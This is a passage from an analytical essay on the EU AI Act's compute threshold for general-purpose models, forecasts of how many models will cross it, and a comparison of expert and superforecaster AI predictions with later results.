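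Most of the bans still fitted general-purpose models. A public authority that denies people services because of an unrelated social score breaks the law whether it uses a simple formula or a reasoning model. General-purpose models were harder to fit into the high-risk rules. A provider must meet most of those requirements before selling a system, so someone has to know its purpose in advance. The bans avoid this difficulty because they cover use as well as sale, and an authority can judge a use when it happens, even if the developer never intended it.

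In 2021 the Commission proposed a manipulation ban that covered subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour. By late 2022 the Council had widened it to techniques that have that effect, and the final Act also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The wider wording suits chatbots better because a system trained to please its users may influence them in ways its developer did not plan. Violations remain hard to prove, because an authority must show that the technique impaired someone's decision and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, the Commission wants a case-by-case analysis.

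Technology had begun to outgrow the ban on emotion recognition at work. The European Commission's 2021 definition of emotion recognition covered only systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, and the final Act kept that condition. The guidelines therefore exclude systems that infer emotions only from written text. By February 2025 an employer could ask an ordinary language model which staff sounded angry or demoralised in their emails, and the ban would not apply.

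## August 2025: the EU's training-compute threshold

The duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, six months after the bans. Unlike the bans, which describe practices in words, the chapter on general-purpose models sets a numerical threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, so researchers can estimate how many models will exceed it on a given day. According to a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, four models had exceeded the threshold by the end of 2023, weeks after negotiators agreed on the Act, and 33 had done so by mid-2025.

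### The presumption and the duty to notify

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as having systemic risk. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high impact capabilities once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools as criteria for designating further models.

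Legislators defined the category by the most advanced models of the day but gave it a fixed compute threshold. To keep the threshold in line with the definition, they required the Commission to amend it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does so through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change. The Omnibus did not change this provision, and the threshold was still 10^25 almost two years after the Act entered into force.

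Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of the point when "it becomes known that it will be met". That point can come long before training ends. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the Act's preamble, training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". The Commission's guidelines extend the duty to the planning phase, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Any company planning a large training run therefore needs to forecast its compute to comply with the law.

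Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Chips in large training runs reach only part of their rated speed, and how much is uncertain. At 40%, reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 130,000 chip-weeks, or 13 weeks on 10,000 chips. At 20% it takes half a year, and at 60% less than nine weeks. A company that has reserved 10,000 of these chips for three months therefore knows that it will come close to the threshold, but may not know whether it will cross it.

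*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that companies give notice when they commit resources to pretraining, and recommends clearer guidance on how certain a company must be. The study does not state the Commission's position.

When notifying the Commission, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model is still classified as a systemic-risk model. The Commission must also publish a list of these models and keep it up to date.

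### Forecasting in the Code of Practice

Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission, to show that they comply. LexisNexis (2025) reported in March that the Code was due by 2 May. The Commission released it on 10 July, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The duties still took effect on time, so providers had only 23 days to prepare with the published Code.

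The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to forecast capability as well as compute. Each signatory writes a framework that sorts systemic risks into tiers. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the framework to include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier their existing models have reached. Signatories may give "time ranges or probability distributions" and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other providers. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

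This is harder than forecasting compute because a company decides how many chips to use but often learns what a model can do only after training it. The measure also sets no standard of accuracy, so a signatory can comply with a very wide range if it justifies that range. Signatories have since discussed the problem in a Commission taskforce. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that they considered combining estimates from different companies into an industry-wide view. That would average out individual errors, though companies that build similar models in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

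The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter published a statement on its scope. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, create a fast way to contest the presumption and explore measures other than compute. They also worried that the AI Office was doing too little forecasting of its own. Its staff faced constant urgent deadlines, so watching the frontier was "nobody's job", and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

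The AI Office may have hundreds of models to examine even if it deals with few companies, because large developers release several models a year. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

### Forecasting the number of models

The experts' warning of "hundreds" is in line with a forecast from April 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models would exceed each of several compute thresholds by the end of each year to 2028. They projected the growth of the world's AI computing power, set aside a share for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes.

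Kumar and Manning had two conflicting estimates of growth in compute. In Epoch AI's database of notable models, total training compute grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Romeo Dean, in a forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, estimated that compute for all AI work would grow 3.4-fold a year. His figure combines yearly growth in the number of chips (1.35-fold), their efficiency (1.65-fold) and the share of them that companies use for AI (1.5-fold). Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight as Epoch's, which produced a growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year (0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3). They acknowledge that the weighting is subjective, and they added random variation around 4.1 in their simulation.

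Following Dean, they assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running models for users. Published estimates of the training share differ widely. An Epoch AI model put it at 90% for 2024.

The forecast divided training compute among models using a pattern from past data. Let *m* be a model's training compute as a fraction of that used for the year's largest model. In each year from 2017 to 2023, models of size *m* or smaller received a share of all training compute close to *m*^*k*, with *k* between about 0.9 and 1.1. If *k* is 1, models that use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest receive 90% of the total, and those that use between a hundredth and a tenth as much receive 9%.

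The result also depends heavily on the largest training run's share of total compute. Suppose developers use *T* compute for training in a year and the largest run takes a share *s*. With *k* = 1, the models within a factor of ten of the largest together use 0.9*T*. The geometric mean of their size range is *sT*/√10, which gives roughly 2.85/*s* such models. That is 57 models if the largest run's share is 5%, and about six if it is 50%. Kumar and Manning varied the share between these values because past shares had ranged widely and they expected more developers to train models near the frontier.

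For each simulated year, they drew models at random from each size range until the models had used up that range's compute, and then counted the models above each threshold. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median cumulative counts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
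| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In the median estimates, developers add 22 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The number added rises each year, although percentage growth slows.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. On this forecast, the change would give the AI Office about two years before it faced the same number of models again. The medians in the 10^26 FLOP column are 47 models at the end of 2027 and 81 at the end of 2028, close to the 45 and 77 in the 10^25 FLOP column two years earlier.

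Legal dates rarely fall at the end of a year, so a forecaster has to interpolate. The last main date in the EU timetable is 2 August 2028, when about 58.5% of that year will have passed. The median for that date is 117 + 0.585 × (165 − 117), or about 145 models, if the count rises by the same number every day, and 117 × (165/117)^0.585, or about 143, if it rises by the same percentage. This two-model difference is negligible next to the forecast's 90% interval, which is roughly 92 to 262 when its ends are interpolated in a straight line.

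The AI Office may supervise more or fewer than 145 models that day. The count includes models that developers have withdrawn or never offered in the EU, and it may include video generators, which might not legally be general-purpose models. Kumar and Manning also warned that the Act might not cover models released before August 2025. That reason for overcounting disappears in August 2027, when the duties start to apply to older models too. But the forecast could also be too low, because it leaves out companies that become providers by substantially modifying someone else's model.

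### Starting from the largest training run

Five weeks later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) approached the question from the opposite direction, first projecting the largest training run and then estimating how many other models would come close to it.

Their forecast has six inputs. Three determine the size of the largest training run: investment in its hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. If past trends in these continue, the largest run will grow 4.6-fold a year. The other three are the number of notable models released each year, the number whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run's, and the historical spread of compute across models. The researchers then drew models at random from the projected spread and counted those above each threshold.

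The forecast has three scenarios, which differ in three of the inputs. In the conservative scenario, investment stops growing because results are disappointing. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
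| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI then checked these figures against the electricity that all the training runs would need. An early version of the median scenario needed more than the world could supply in 2030, so Epoch AI cut the scenario's investment in the largest run from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Kumar and Manning's method instead limits total compute from the outset.

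Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP was 7 at the end of 2025 and 47 at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's was about 10 and about 80. Much of the gap probably comes from the assumptions about growth. Kumar and Manning reduce the share of compute used for training in 2027, so their total training compute grows only about threefold that year, while Epoch AI's largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold.

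The ranges also mean different things. Kumar and Manning forecast 24 models at the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 12 to 38. Epoch AI's range of 10 to 80 runs between two scenarios that its researchers consider plausible extremes, and they attach no probability to it. The wider range therefore does not show that Epoch AI is less certain about the same quantity.

The forecasts also differ in what they count as a model. Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. Kumar and Manning count released models and do not state a comparable rule for variants. According to Epoch AI, the Commission's guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A regulator's count could therefore differ from both forecasts even if every compute estimate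 were correct.

Both forecasts probably undercount models as a threshold falls behind the frontier. They rely on Epoch AI's database, which includes only notable models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or cost more than $1 million to train. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. In 2025 most models above 10^25 FLOP were notable because they were near the frontier. By 2028 that amount of compute will be ordinary, so the database will miss more models.

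Kumar and Manning tried to correct for this by assigning more compute to smaller models. Their strongest correction raises the median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 from 165 to 359. A milder one gives 221, but they report exactly the same results for an unrelated change in assumptions, so one of the two sets of results is probably a mistake.

### Comparing the forecasts with later data

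Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting model on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts always fell within its 90% interval. For 2023, the median forecast was four AI models above 10^25 FLOP, which matched the data. However, they had fitted the forecasting model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years it was tested on. In four of the twelve comparisons for fixed thresholds, the forecast and the result were both zero. The test shows that the method can reproduce past counts, but it provides little evidence of how well the method predicts future ones.

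In a stricter test, Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024 and was off by five models on average across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. However, it tested a simpler version, which extended the trend in training compute without building it up from investment and hardware.

The newest models on Epoch AI's published list of 33 date from mid-2025. Interpolating Kumar and Manning's medians for 2 August 2025 gives 36, which is close. But they already knew of about 30 such models when they published in April, so they were forecasting only a few months ahead. The list also slightly overcounts, because it includes three video generators and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. Without these four, it has 29 models.

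Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls the second estimate speculative. To reach the median forecasts for the end of 2025, developers needed to release five to eight more such models in about half a year. The list ends too early to show whether they did. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* uses Epoch AI's wider database up to August 2026 and finds that the compute of the largest training runs was still growing exponentially. That supports one of the main assumptions behind the forecasts, but it does not show how many other developers kept up.

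### A threshold tied to the largest model

A regulator could keep the number of covered models from growing by raising the threshold as the largest models use more compute. In one version described by Kumar and Manning, the regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months, and extra duties would apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecasts are 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, and the 90% intervals for those years span 6 to 35.

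The estimated number of models near the frontier is 2.85/*s*, where *s* is the largest run's share of total compute. The estimate does not depend on the total *T*, so the count stays stable unless *s* changes. The actual counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

Grok-3 used the most training compute of any model on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025, an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Of the 25 models on the list with numerical estimates, only six used at least a tenth of that (4.6 × 10^25 FLOP). The EU's fixed threshold also covers Mistral Large, which used about a fortieth of Grok-3's compute.

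The Commission's stated aim is for the threshold to "single out the most advanced models". By August 2025 it was already doing this poorly. It captured all of that summer's frontier models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), but it also covered many models well behind them. The number of models above the threshold had outgrown the handful that legislators knew in 2023.

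One objection to a moving threshold is that a company would have to forecast its competitors' largest training runs to know whether its own model would be covered. The bigger objection is that a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when another company trains a larger one. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice of threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

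### What training compute leaves out

Outsiders often cannot tell which side of the threshold a model is on. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When developers disclose too little, its researchers often estimate a language model's compute from its test scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, at 1.5 × 10^25, on the wrong side of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but might be above it.

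The Commission is better placed because providers have to give it their training-compute figures. It still has to trust those figures because, as Ansari points out, no regulator has an independent technical means of checking them.

Even an exact compute figure becomes less informative as training methods improve. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, the gain from August 2025 to August 2028 would be between about 6-fold and 150-fold. A developer could then match a 2025 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

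This makes it hard to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower it, because smaller training runs can produce the same capabilities. But cheaper computation brings less wealthy developers above a fixed threshold, and the added burden on them and on regulators is a reason to raise it. Evidence that models just above the threshold pose little risk would be another reason to raise it. Article 51 mentions both algorithms and hardware without indicating a direction, so the Commission would have to decide whether it cares more about a fixed level of danger or about the most advanced models, though the definition of high impact capabilities favours a focus on the most advanced models.

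Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 also weaken the link between training compute and capability. They can give better answers when their operators let them use more computation on each question, which does not add to their training compute. Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from their test scores, because the scores partly reflect this extra computation. A forecast of model counts could also mislead, because if developers moved compute from training to use, fewer models would cross the threshold while capabilities continued to improve.

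The EU's rules deal with part of this problem. Once a model has systemic-risk status, signatories of the Code recognise that risk assessment should consider the computing power available when people use it. The Commission can also give that status to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But in both cases, someone has to notice the risk by other means.

A model's compute total also depends on which training stages count. The Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. But they cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They wrote before OpenAI released o1, which learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement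 learning (training by trial and reward) after pretraining. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, among the developments that undermine compute thresholds. The Act's broader count now looks better, although it is harder to measure.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to the whole approach. It says a threshold based on a single dimension departs from the technologically neutral definition of AI systems that legislators had built the rest of the Act on.

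### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they defend it because regulators need something they can measure early. A company can estimate compute before training starts, but it can test capabilities only once a model exists and count users only after release. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and a company that cuts compute to avoid the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Cloud providers can help verify how much compute a company used, and because large runs are expensive, the threshold spares most small developers.

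Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter to tell regulators which models to examine. Test results and risk assessments should then determine what safeguards a developer needs. In their view, catching some harmless models does little harm if developers can quickly show that those models are harmless. The researcher Sara Hooker had argued in 2024 that compute thresholds might soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism paid too little attention to the limited role a threshold should have.

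The argument is convincing for the duty to notify, which is easy for a developer to meet and gives the Commission early warning. It is weaker for the more demanding systemic-risk duties that follow, which apply unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception. When four models were above the threshold, almost all of them belonged there, so exceptions could be rare. If 145 models were above it, many would be far behind the frontier, and the Commission would have to handle exceptions routinely or raise the threshold.

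## Expert forecasts for 2025 and 2026 compared with results

Regulators can't learn what AI models can do by counting those above a compute threshold, so policymakers often ask experts. Since 2022, researchers have collected enough dated forecasts to compare them with results. Experts mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but their record on its wider effects is more mixed.

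### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

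Four of those questions concerned AI's performance on tests. Three were about MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

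| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One unexpected result would be weak evidence against a forecaster, because about one in ten of the events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. But all four of these events happened. If the questions had been independent, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. However, all four results came from the same general improvement in language models, so the questions mostly tested one belief about the pace of AI.

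Although the superforecasters made larger errors on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, but the no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI tests.

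The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The medians did slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median also cannot remove an error that most of the group shares, as on the Olympiad question.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected companies to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The participants did not consistently underestimate technological progress, so a regulator could not correct their forecasts by always assuming faster progress.

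Other contests from those years had similar results for language models, but not for every AI forecast. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins and still underestimated it in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had improved. The best calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

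An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found no bias in the forecasts from an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI. The analyst noted where each result fell within the crowd's forecast distribution. If forecasts are well calibrated, results fall equally often in every tenth of that distribution, and a statistical test found no departure from this pattern. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares surveys of AI researchers with later events. Some of the milestones it covers arrived later than the researchers had expected.

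### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. The researchers survey them regularly and ask superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. According to *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks answered the second survey. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained many of their answers in writing.

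For most quantities, each panellist gives a median and the values they think the result has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The researchers report the median of these medians as the view of the "median expert". Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement among experts and uncertainty within each expert's forecast each account for about half of the total variation. If they measured variation as variance, a regulator who looked only at the spread of the experts' medians would see about 71% of the full standard deviation (the square root of 0.51).

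The professions barely differed in their forecasts, so replacing the economists with more computer scientists would not have changed the median much.

The table compares three of the median expert's forecasts with results. The forecasts come from Murphy and colleagues and from two Forecasting Research Institute publications, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The FrontierMath results come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd.

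| Measure | When asked | Median expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest task that a model completes with 80% probability | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

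The forecasts were most clearly wrong on FrontierMath, where AI passed the median expert's figure for 2030 more than three years early. The public's median was even lower, at 50%. Todd, who is also on the panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most.

The LiveCodeBench Pro result is weaker evidence, though it looks just as dramatic, because the relevant set had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them, or 33%, a score that a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 62% could plausibly get. When the institute asked the question, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Todd gives a higher best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems in a set of 15. Both scores are far above the forecast of 14%, but there are too few problems to tell precisely how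 wrong the experts were.

The time-horizon forecast went out of date quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April, the panellists saw a starting value of 1.5 hours. Their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implied a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model that was almost as high as the year-end forecast. The experts' growth rate may have been reasonable, but the starting value was already too low.

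The panel was also asked when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two, and its groups gave median dates between 2028 and 2033. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably drawn level. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, a company that certifies superforecasters, argues that headlines about the benchmark have claimed more than its evidence supports.

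### A vote share reported as a probability

The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues misreported one of the panel's early findings. The researchers had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and the experts had predicted what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. That version gave the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the average expert's probability that the scenario would occur.

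A predicted vote share equals a probability only under special conditions. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* if it does not. The average share is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which equals *p* for every *p* only if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, meaning that the panel would always agree. If *a* is 80% and *b* is 17%, an expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance would expect a share of 23%. Another expert, 51% sure that progress will be unmistakably rapid, might report the most likely share instead of the average and answer 100%.

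Readers raised the problem in November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for revising both the paper and the announcement. The blogger titotal published a full analysis of the error. One of the paper's authors defended the question's design because a later vote gives researchers something to score. That is an advantage, since no test score measures "rapid progress" directly, but a forecast of the vote is still not a probability that the rapid scenario will happen.

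Critics also objected to the three scenarios that experts had to choose from. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so no scenario matched the view of an expert who expected less than that. The FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time-horizon forecasts have neither problem, because panellists gave numbers for quantities that others could measure.

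### Unsolved mathematics

Experts made their largest errors on original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, AI took 21 months to do what the researchers had expected to take about 29 years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

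The panel did better than the researchers had. In the summer of 2025, its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. A 60% chance by 2040 is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% each year, so a solution in 2026 would be very early but would not contradict the forecast.

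Some panellists with low forecasts reasoned from base rates, meaning how often such events had happened before. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems since 2000. At that pace, the chance that anyone would solve another by 2040 is about 45%, with or without AI. The method is normally sound, but it assumes that the future will resemble the past, and AI systems had now begun to solve mathematical problems too.

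Forecasters had little warning of one AI result in mathematics, even in the final months before it. In mid-2026 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, although only 17 people had answered and the question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. Yet in August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining Millennium problems as still out of AI's reach.

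Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, despite expecting faster progress than most people on other questions. Todd had assumed that a wide gap would remain between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new mathematical ideas.

### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

People who already believed AI was advancing quickly made more accurate forecasts. A survey taken around the start of 2025 collected 421 people's forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of that year. The organisers recruited respondents mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had worked in it for five years or less. The table gives their median forecasts and the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters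 predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
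| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, while some other medians were too high and others too low. Some forecasters thought developers would be reluctant to publish high Cybench scores, because these might suggest that a model was dangerous. They expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep rising to the limit, as benchmark scores often do once they start to climb. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the others.

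Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecaster correctly thought the levels for cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour would probably rise, but gave only a 30% chance to a rise in the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened. A question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI removed the category. Regulators who tie a forecast to a company's own risk scale face the same difficulty.

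The median revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. It included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

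The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, went further than most forecasts and described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against events. They calculated how fast each measured quantity moved relative to the scenario, so a change predicted to take 12 months that took 16 moved at 75% of the predicted pace. They estimated overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

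The average depends on how the measures are combined. In the original February grading, the mean was 75% when every prediction was weighted equally instead of averaged by category, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that method less informative. Results also varied widely between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also thought that no company had yet carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, although they were very unsure of this.

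Forecasters should keep exact records because the grade a forecast receives can depend on which version is used. Progress on time horizons ran at 104% of the pace in a central path from the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the published graph, which contained an error.

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from several groups over 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, while experts had done somewhat better. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Two of Todd's own five panel forecasts missed, and both were too low. The main reason Todd gives is that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway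 between the old trend and the new one, which continued.

### Forecasts that were too fast

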